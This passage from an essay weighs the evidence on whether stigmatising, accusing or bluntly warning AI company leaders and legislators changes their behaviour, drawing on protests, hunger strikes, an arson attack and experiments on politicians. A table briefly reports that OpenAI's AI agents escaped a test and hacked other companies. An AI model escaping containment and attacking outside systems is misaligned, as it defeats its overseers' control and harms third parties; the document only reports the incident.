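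The evidence supports only part of this. Every company in the Index had access to the same criteria, yet Meta rose and xAI fell. Despite advice on how to improve, the Chinese companies didn't publish frameworks and the leading companies weakened their pledges. Polluters with bad ratings faced the same rating system in every industry but responded only in some. Criteria are evidently not enough. Someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, a customer or an investor, probably has to care about the result.

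It is less clear whether criteria are necessary. KLD's analysts relied partly on their own judgement, for example about how serious a lawsuit was, and firms still responded. Neither pollution study included companies that received a bad rating without an explanation, so neither can show that such companies would have dismissed it.

The institute could test the explanation by drawing up ten equally cheap improvements for each of the nine companies and publishing a random five for each as advice. If the companies later made the unpublished improvements just as often as the published ones, publishing the advice would have achieved nothing. This test could detect only a large effect. With 45 improvements in each group, if companies made 20% of the unpublished ones, they would have to make about 40% of the published ones before we could confidently rule out chance.

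To test whether a bare grade invites dismissal, the institute would need more companies, such as the hundreds of smaller AI developers it has never graded. It could privately send half of them only a grade and the other half a grade with its criteria and three suggested improvements, then compare how many in each group improve and how many answer the next survey. The explanation would be wrong if the bare grades worked just as well.

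## Campaigns that accuse AI company leaders

The Future of Life Institute tells badly graded companies how to earn a better grade, but Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks AI companies' work is itself shameful. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he calls those building artificial general intelligence "traitors to our species" and writes, "We have to denounce them as the Bad Guys". He includes people who work on safety at the same companies, and he wants all of them to feel intense shame.

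### How stigma is supposed to work

AI companies need researchers, investors, suppliers and freedom from government interference, and Miller thinks moral disgust could deprive them of all four. He argues that researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to admiration and, unlike scientists in contentious fields such as behaviour genetics, haven't had decades to become less sensitive to criticism. They could also easily find well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming. Investors would worry about being tainted by association, and legislators would find it easier to pass bans. As precedents, Miller cites slavery and the public horror at mustard gas in the First World War, which helped bring about international bans on chemical weapons.

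He opposes violence, and has written that the movement would need enough stigma to stop AI for a few decades but not so much that anyone gets hurt. One person who agreed with much of his case doubted that anyone could control public anger that precisely.

In both of Miller's historical examples, stigma worked largely on people other than the accused. British abolitionists won over a public that mostly owned no slaves, and Parliament then paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation. The owners lost the vote in Parliament, but there is little sign that shame persuaded them. Similarly, few civilians had any use for mustard gas. But many of the people who would have to shun AI researchers use chatbots at work.

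Commenters replied to Miller that stigma works only once most people agree with it. Until then, a small group that shuns a widely admired profession may mainly isolate itself.

### Who would feel the shame?

The blogger Scott Alexander considered a milder version of this strategy in an essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that people who worried about AI were about that close to the people who built it. One argument was that the worried group should perhaps "glare a little" at friends who took jobs building AI.

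Alexander also gave reasons against criticizing AI companies. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, he argued that it would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first.

A statement from July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much companies differ. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of who had signed by the first evening:

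| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz adds that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatories. If stigma drove every signatory to resign, Anthropic would lose about five times as large a share of its staff as Google, and xAI would lose almost no one. That fits Alexander's argument, but signing shows that someone is worried about AI, not that they are easy to shame. An Anthropic researcher who has spent years justifying her job to worried friends may be harder to embarrass than a Google engineer who has never had to.

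Alexander's objection also applies only to shame that people inside the companies feel. If public disgust leads to a law, the law binds careful and reckless companies alike, at least within one country. Miller's comparison with chemical weapons relies on disgust leading to law.

### The accused and the onlookers

A public accusation reaches both the people it accuses and the wider public. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote an open letter telling Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that their companies were "losing control" of AI, with "potentially cataclysmic results" (Sanders, 2026). The three men already knew what had gone wrong at their own companies, but many voters did not. A letter like this could annoy its recipients and still succeed with other readers.

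In the experiments on moral rebels, observers sometimes preferred the rebel whom other participants disliked. Onlookers may likewise enjoy an accusation even if the accused leader resents it.

Miller hopes that onlookers are ready to stigmatise AI researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. AI is clearly unpopular, but the poll asked about the technology, and voters can dislike AI without thinking that the people who build it are wicked.

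*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey question that comes closer to blame. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 42% said that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said that they do. Distrust fell short of a majority, although it may have grown since, and it is much milder than stigma. Miller's strategy depends on people who would be ashamed if their daughter took a job at OpenAI, and a pollster could ask about that directly.

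So commenters who say Miller is too early have a reasonable case. Many Americans share the campaigners' dislike of AI, but neither poll shows that most of them condemn the people who build it.

### Which messages move onlookers

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random. Participants chose the most and least compelling of the four, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each message therefore appeared about

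1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500 times

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces participants to choose between messages, so the lowest-ranked message may still be better than no message. Participants also had to guess what would motivate them, and the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that attitudes can be poor predictors of signatures. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger policy on AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

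The test varied themes and did not compare insulting messages with polite ones. But the focus groups suggest one reason why a villain might help. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw their own risk of losing work as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that blamed executives would give them somebody else to hold responsible. Some people already blame executives without prompting. One participant from Illinois said that the rich "tech bros" behind AI "just see dollar signs".

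A researcher could test whether accusing AI company leaders makes onlookers more likely to support a campaign. One group would read "AI could replace you within five years", a second would read the same warning with "and the men who run AI companies will get rich from it" added, and a third would see neither. The researcher would then compare how many people in each group signed a real petition.

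### The case against making enemies

An accusation could persuade onlookers and still do harm if it convinces two powerful groups that they are enemies. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay that prompted a long argument among people worried about AI, raises this concern. It argues that groups stop looking for agreements that would suit both when they expect to have to destroy each other. Loudly announcing that two leaders hate each other makes this a little more likely, even if it is true.

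The essay grades such remarks by how much enmity they promote. Answering "I'm not sure" when asked in private whether two leaders hate each other promotes none, while telling one of them in a prominent post that the other wants to destroy him promotes a great deal. The essay's real-world example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Yudkowsky was accusing the executives, and Hegseth was the onlooker, though one commenter thought Yudkowsky was really addressing political leaders in general.

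Several commenters objected that enmity can be one-sided. If an AI company already treats the public as an obstacle, they argued, people who don't notice will lose, so it helps to warn them. Another commenter, worried about honesty, said that Altman and Amodei plainly dislike each other. He argued that anyone planning an international agreement that assumes they will cooperate will plan worse if people keep quiet about this to avoid bad feeling.

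The essay concedes that these benefits may outweigh the harm in a given case. Its argument is most convincing for a pause, because rival companies would have to believe each other's promises. But the dislike between Altman and Amodei didn't stop their companies from both endorsing the employees' statement in July 2026. Endorsing a statement requires little of a company, though, so we would learn more from seeing whether either would let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

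One commenter suggested condemning people's actions without labelling the people themselves, because a researcher who is called a murderer may come to see himself as one and act accordingly. Kraut's result for people labelled "uncharitable" weakly supports this. Another commenter thought that calling researchers evil for estimating a risk differently drives away those who might have changed their minds. This was only an impression, and it fits the evidence on disliking the messenger better than the evidence on rejecting the message.

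### Hunger strikes and a simpler demand

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He demanded that the company stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to bring about an international halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking to meet Amodei. He told a fellow striker the story of Sodom, the biblical city that God agreed to spare if it contained ten righteous people, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." Two weeks into the strike, the company had not publicly responded.

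Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter. He asked the company to halt development if its competitors did the same. He fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while another striker, Denys Sheremet, continued.

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said. Amodei said at the same meeting that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* describes both men as sounding helpless. Stop The AI Race, the group behind Trazzi's later protests, presents Hassabis's reply as an answer to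 the main demand of the London protest. Hassabis may not have been thinking of the protesters, although they could have helped bring the question into public discussion.

The group then made the same demand in street protests. Dozens of people joined its march to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026, according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). On 11 July, a crowd in the low hundreds walked from OpenAI to Anthropic with a marching band. They wanted the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other major company credibly did the same.

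An executive can agree to the milder demand without admitting wrongdoing. To answer Reichstadter's question about his right to risk people's lives, Amodei would first have had to accept the accusation. The milder demand also attracted at least one onlooker. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he would have stayed away from a general march against AI, but came to this one because it had an objective that someone could conceivably meet.

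Sloan also compares the demand with a passage that the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had recently published. The institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did the same and there were systems to verify it. That is close to what the marchers wanted, but "expect" is weaker than "commit", and those systems don't exist yet.

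Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause on its own, and it has since weakened that pledge. The passage's offer of a conditional pause may therefore be a retreat, although it would be a concession from a company that had never made such a promise.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*).

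The suspect had posted 34 messages on a public forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. One read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack. It said he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Another group, Stop AI, also condemned the attack. It said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped taking part when told it would.

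Altman responded within hours. In a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their toddler, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as Fortune (2026) reported. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* responded that Altman and other AI chief executives had themselves spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms.

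Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks had used against AI safety donors, blamed the campaigners. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), she said that nobody should be surprised if an anxious young follower turns to violence when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could also feed resentment.

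Weiss-Blatt objects to frightening claims, so politer wording would not answer her, and her objection would apply equally to the plain letter to the philanthropist. If she is right, advocates would have to stop stating the danger as they see it. Transformer gives a reason to doubt her account. Decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. One attack on Altman's house can't settle the matter, because millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone and almost none of them have attacked it.

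Miller's strategy carries a more specific risk because it involves telling the public that particular people are traitors to the human species. Most who hear this may only refuse a job at OpenAI, but campaigners can't control who else hears it. Transformer reports that people familiar with AI quickly condemned the attack, while many others online joked about it or asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. These commenters are a poor sample of the public, but their comments show that some onlookers were already angrier than the campaigners.

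Peaceful campaigners also lost time and goodwill because of the attack. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organisation, was flying to Washington to prepare for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the firebombing when she landed.

### What changed the companies' positions?

By the end of July 2026, the heads of the leading companies sounded much more like their critics. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a case for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development.

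Campaigners could claim some of the credit, but other events came at about the same time.

| Change | Campaign before it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June: Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause | March in San Francisco, 11 weeks earlier | Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic feared AI might soon build its own successors |
| 29 July: Altman speaks of the "need" to slow down | Second march, 18 days earlier | OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies |
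| 18 August: OpenAI pauses some model work | Sanders's letter, 8 days earlier | OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, Astra, posed critical cybersecurity risks |

Altman's account favours the second explanation. He said that the hacking was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An executive has reasons to credit his own judgement rather than protesters, so his account doesn't prove that the campaigns had no influence. They may have familiarised executives with the idea of a pause, which made it easier to adopt once something frightened them. But a serious accident explains the change much better than marches by a few hundred people do.

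Between March and August 2026, Altman and his company faced protests, a violent attack and an accusatory letter from a senator, and he ended up closer to his critics' view of the danger. This counts against a strong claim that hostility backfires, but we can't tell whether he would have moved faster without it.

The events of August also complicate Alexander's prediction about who would slow down. Anthropic had the more cautious reputation, yet it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI paused some work four days later (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic may have had better safeguards. Either way, a campaigner trying to predict which company would slow down could easily have guessed wrong. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

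The employees' statement succeeded partly because its signers accused nobody. They asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the race. Mowshowitz thought the statement was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatures. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it "softpedaling" and complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. They may both be right, since a blunter text could have described the danger more honestly, but Amodei and the chief scientists might not have signed it.

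### An accusation from a colleague

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives". Protesters had been making similar accusations outside Anthropic's building for a year.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended his colleagues' intentions. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

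Monin's experiments suggest that people who stayed at Anthropic would resent someone who left on principle. Hubinger showed no resentment, at least in public. But he already believed that AI could kill everyone, so Coxon didn't have to change his mind. Other colleagues may have been less generous in private.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was more skeptical of executives who called for restraint. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. An executive can sincerely support a pause that everyone must join and still oppose a modest law that would bind his company next year. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly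 reporting serious incidents.

On the day Coxon announced his departure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Even if every American chief executive made the promise Stop the AI Race seeks, the condition would not be met until Chinese developers joined too. The companies say they need governments to arrange that.

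## Warnings and briefings to legislators

An international pause would need governments' agreement, and most of the milder laws that advocates want need legislators' votes. Legislators are also easier to study than billionaires or chief executives, because there are thousands of them, anyone can write to them, and much of what they do is public. Political scientists have therefore been able to run randomised experiments on serving politicians, including one that threatened their reputations.

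### A letter about getting caught

In the summer of 2012 two political scientists wrote to several hundred American state legislators, warning that "politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk" if someone exposes the lie. They reminded each legislator that PolitiFact, an organisation that rates the truth of politicians' claims, had a branch in the state. They enclosed two articles about claims it had rated "pants on fire", its lowest grade, and asked whether legislators would lose their seats over such verdicts. They sent two more letters before the November election.

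In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) picked the recipients at random from 1,169 legislators in nine states. A second group got a neutral letter that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third group got no letter. Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who, by election day, had received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had their factual claims questioned in the press.

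| Group | Legislators | Poor PolitiFact rating | Claim questioned in the press | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | 392 | 4 (1.0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| Neutral letter | 386 | 9 (2.4%) | 5 (1.3%) | 14 (3.7%) |
| No letter | 391 | 5 (1.3%) | 3 (0.8%) | 8 (2.0%) |

(The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages that Nyhan and Reifler give for each group.)

The last two groups did not differ reliably, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them. Compared with this combined group, the threatening letter cut the share of legislators in trouble from 2.8% to 1.3%. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 3 percentage points. The result was significant on a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided one.

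Combining the neutral-letter and no-letter groups makes it harder to see whether the threat backfired, because only the no-letter group shows what happens without a message. Five of the threatened legislators got into trouble, compared with eight of those who received no letter, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the threat's apparent benefit comes from the neutral-letter group, which did worst of all, probably through bad luck. The threat may have made legislators more careful. There is no sign it made them defiant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a slight backfire.

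The researchers also measured only which legislators were caught making false claims. PolitiFact rated just 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the study, so most false claims presumably escaped notice. The threatened legislators got no less press coverage than the others, which suggests they hadn't simply spoken less in public, though they may have made fewer specific claims.

There is stronger evidence that the threat annoyed people. Nyhan and Reifler enclosed a postage-paid postcard and asked legislators to sign and return it to confirm that they had read the letter. Of the legislators who got the neutral letter, 34% did so, compared with 21% of those who got the threatening one, though some may have worried that signing would look like a confession. Two legislators complained to a university ethics board. The study found no sign that the threatened legislators were less careful about the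 truth than those who got the neutral letter.

Siyuan Ma (2023), in *Fact-checking as a deterrent?*, tested the same idea with a different warning, based on a partnership between local news outlets and fact-checkers. Ma examined the accuracy of legislators' tweets around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and found only "limited evidence" that the warning made a difference, even in areas where the partnership operated. An impeachment is a hard test, because a legislator's voters may care more about loyalty than accuracy. Still, with one borderline result and one mostly negative one, there is little reason to be confident that such warnings work.

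### Why a warning is not an insult

Nyhan and Reifler warned legislators that someone else could later damage their reputations if they said something false. A legislator could avoid that loss by checking her facts. An insult to her status is different because it has already lowered her standing by the time she reads it, and she can't undo that by being careful afterward.

An advocate for AI regulation could send a legislator a warning, such as "Reporters will compare your vote on this bill with your promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems," or an insult, such as "You are going to break your promise because AI companies pay for your campaigns." A legislator who votes for the bill after the warning may only be protecting her seat. After the insult, she might vote for it to prove the advocate wrong, or against it to show that nobody can bully her. The 2012 experiment doesn't help us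 predict which.

The difference is slightly blurred even in Nyhan and Reifler's letter, because sending a politician a sentence about politicians who lie hints that she might be one of them.

An Italian experiment went further by publicly embarrassing politicians. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2022) tracked every public statement by 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. During ten of those weeks, the researchers randomly chose one politician who had said something false the week before. Pagella Politica, a fact-checking company, then published a correction, tagged the politician on Twitter and ran a video about it aimed at the area around parliament.

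The corrected politicians made fewer false statements, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the improvement lasted at least eight weeks. Other members of their parties did not change, so the improvement apparently came from being corrected personally rather than from learning that fact-checkers exist. But the corrected politicians also made fewer statements overall, and fewer of their statements could be fact-checked. If campaigners publicly corrected a legislator for saying that no AI system has ever escaped a test, she might stop saying it, but she might also stop saying anything definite about AI.

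Only ten politicians received a correction. A correction disputes one claim without questioning the speaker's motives, so even this experiment did not test the effect of an insult.

### Stories and facts about AI, by email

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University tested messages about AI itself. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send about 7,300 US state legislators emails inviting them to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

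There were six versions. Some legislators got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got neutral expert information with a fact sheet, or only background about the think tank. Each type had either an economic and geopolitical theme or a social and ethical one. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

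*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the background email. The difference between expert information and stories was not statistically reliable. The ethical theme worked as well as the economic one with legislators of both parties. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed laws on AI or if their legislature was well staffed.

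These are relative increases. If 3 legislators in 100 had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would mean 4 in 100. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and a click doesn't show how the legislator would vote. The examples that Schiff and Schiff give are also mild. A legislator can accept that facial recognition led the police to the wrong man without changing her view of much else, but she would have to rethink a lot more to accept that AI could kill everyone.

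### Telling British politicians about extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes that larger claim openly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes how she and her colleagues briefed more than 70 British politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. The politicians were split fairly evenly between MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

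At the end of each meeting, ControlAI asked the legislator to support a public statement that mentions extinction. One in three did, although people had told the organisation at the outset that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and she hands the politician the list of people who signed it. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, along with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Some politicians are surprised or uncomfortable, and she tells them that she felt the same when she first saw it. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the politician will ask how, and a policy adviser nobody has heard of will then have to prove it.

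García Martínez cites the executives whom Geoffrey Miller wants to stigmatise to support her case. A politician who likes Hassabis can accept what she says without turning against him, which may make it more convincing. Some politicians reply that the executives are exaggerating to attract investors. She calls this a fair concern, but points out that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

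García Martínez's other advice is mostly about not making people feel stupid. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for simple tasks. They welcomed a meeting where they could ask "silly questions". When one insisted that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, ControlAI did not lecture the politician about corporate governance. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which lets the politician find the weakness in the argument.

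She also sent repeated reminders to politicians who hadn't replied, but never reproached them for being slow. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. This is mildly encouraging for advocates who worry that persistence will provoke reactance.

García Martínez judges a meeting by what the politician does afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague or offering to host an event. She does not treat friendliness as proof that it went well, because British politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that she has wasted their time.

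### One in two of whom?

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters and had held more than 160 meetings, according to an evaluation that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the politicians who did not yet support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% later did. This figure excludes anyone who signed before a meeting or without one.

The rate had risen from about one in three a year earlier. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, or politicians may have found it easier to join a list that already had a hundred names. AI had also advanced a lot in that year, which would have helped any campaign.

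The meetings don't seem to account for the whole list. If all 160 were with different politicians who had yet to be convinced, the number who signed as a result would be about

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78

That leaves 47 who joined some other way, though this estimate is rough because more than one politician may have attended some meetings. ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten supporters.

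The bigger difficulty is that politicians chose whether to meet ControlAI. The organisation wrote to every lawmaker in the country, and its 125 supporters are about 9% of them. Most of the others never had a meeting. Some were busy, and some may have thought the subject ridiculous, but a politician put off by talk of extinction could also decline the invitation and would then not be counted in the conversion rate. The 48.5% rate therefore covers only politicians who were willing to spend 45 minutes discussing AI with a stranger.

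ControlAI also had no comparison group that heard a gentler message. A briefing on fraud and job losses, followed by the same request for binding regulation, might have persuaded 70% of the same politicians, or only 20%. ControlAI could easily have found out part of the answer by mentioning extinction in a random half of its invitations. With about 700 politicians in each group, and about one in nine agreeing to meet, it could reliably have detected a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share who agreed.

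The sentence about extinction in ControlAI's statement only reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads think the risk should be a priority, so a politician can sign it without sharing that view. The statement does assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", which is a strong claim for a politician to endorse. It accuses no one, praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, and asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

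Signing takes a minute and doesn't bind anyone to vote a certain way. But lgonza considers the request demanding, because supporters have to attach their names to an unfamiliar cause. Both can be true, since a backbencher who signs risks some mockery but very little else.

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a bill on climate and nature, gained 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI gained about 94 a year, which is impressive for a team with three people briefing British politicians. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't show whether ControlAI succeeded because of its bluntness or despite it.

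The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of their information and had the chance to comment on a draft, and they conclude that it deserves more funding. They disclose all this. Readers can easily check the names of supporters, but not how many politicians listened politely and then refused.

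### A lobbyist who changed nobody's mind

An experiment in an American state legislature shows that a success rate can mislead without a comparison group. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with a disabled veteran who lobbied for bills to help other veterans. He was well connected and briefed 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, each on four bills chosen at random. A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same kind of briefing. The researchers then checked which legislators publicly backed each bill as cosponsors.

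| Who briefed the legislator | How often the legislator backed the bill |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The veteran | 13.5% |
| The staff member | 26.7% |

About one in seven of the veteran's briefings was followed by the legislator's public support, but legislators backed the bills at least as often when nobody briefed them. Counting only his own meetings would therefore have made his briefings look effective. The staff member did better, partly through luck in which bills came up. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staff member's effect at about 4 percentage points. In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed legislators about funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support. Sending the legislators research reports made no detectable difference.

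ControlAI has better grounds than the veteran for claiming influence over legislators. Legislators already knew about veterans' bills and could have cosponsored them without being asked, but hardly any British politician would have issued a statement about superintelligence unprompted. The briefings, or at least the requests, must have produced most of the signatures, but it is unknown how much the warning about extinction contributed.

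The experiment also supports García Martínez's decision to let famous people make the argument for her, since the same information worked when it came from someone with no stake in the issue. Another study that Camp and colleagues describe found that lobbyists could win over a legislator's aide, but only by taking the aide out to dinner. If trust matters that much, an advocate who belittles a politician loses trust that a good argument may not replace.

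### From signatures to laws

Some British politicians have done more than sign. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, and would require the government to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. By early May the House of Commons had not considered it.

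Backbenchers usually propose an amendment to make a minister respond, so this one is better evidence than a signature but much weaker evidence than a law. It does show that at least a few politicians who heard the blunt version were still willing to work with ControlAI a year later. This is one of the few cases where we can see whether a relationship lasted.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, lgonza reports. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Max Tegmark testified, as did David Krueger, who had called the companies' lack of credible safety plans scandalous. The invitations suggest that these witnesses had not repelled lawmakers, since committees seldom invite people they strongly dislike, though they often invite people they disagree with.

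The American results are harder to judge. ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages asking for a ban on superintelligence. Those figures measure effort, not how many members agreed or how many offices stopped answering.

By September 2026, members of Congress could hear the claim without a briefing. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger's reply agreeing about the danger spread with it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the alarm in Washington as "slowly intensifying". Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing. But he had already accused the companies of losing control, so his actions don't show that the warnings persuaded him.

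Many people took Hubinger's reply as a blunder or as marketing for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger hadn't insulted anyone, so frankness can damage a messenger's reputation even when it threatens no one's status. A few days of online reaction can't show whether the reply also made legislators less willing to act.

### The official who was more worried than the guests

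Nate Soares's June 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who work on AI policy should say bluntly and often what they believe about the danger. He thinks listeners notice embarrassment, so a politician won't take extinction seriously if the advocate sounds embarrassed to mention it. Soares later complained about the soft wording of the AI employees' statement.

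Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could begin within three years.

This story fits what happened to ControlAI, whose advisers also underestimated what politicians would put up with. Advocates may be softening their message for an audience that doesn't need it. But Soares chose the example to support his argument, and the official was already worried. Another official who found the conversation absurd might have said nothing and avoided the next dinner. Testimony like this can show that some officials tolerate bluntness, but not how many don't.

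Soares was also rebuking his allies. Calling plain speaking courageous implies that advocates who hedge lack courage. That is a ranking message, but it is about the other dinner guests rather than the official.

### Can an advocate be blunt without belittling anyone?

In ControlAI's meetings, García Martínez tells politicians that AI could cause human extinction while protecting their standing, and her results suggest that it is possible to do both. They are evidence of how politicians respond to a frightening claim made politely, but almost no evidence of how they would respond if she added that they should have known all this years ago.

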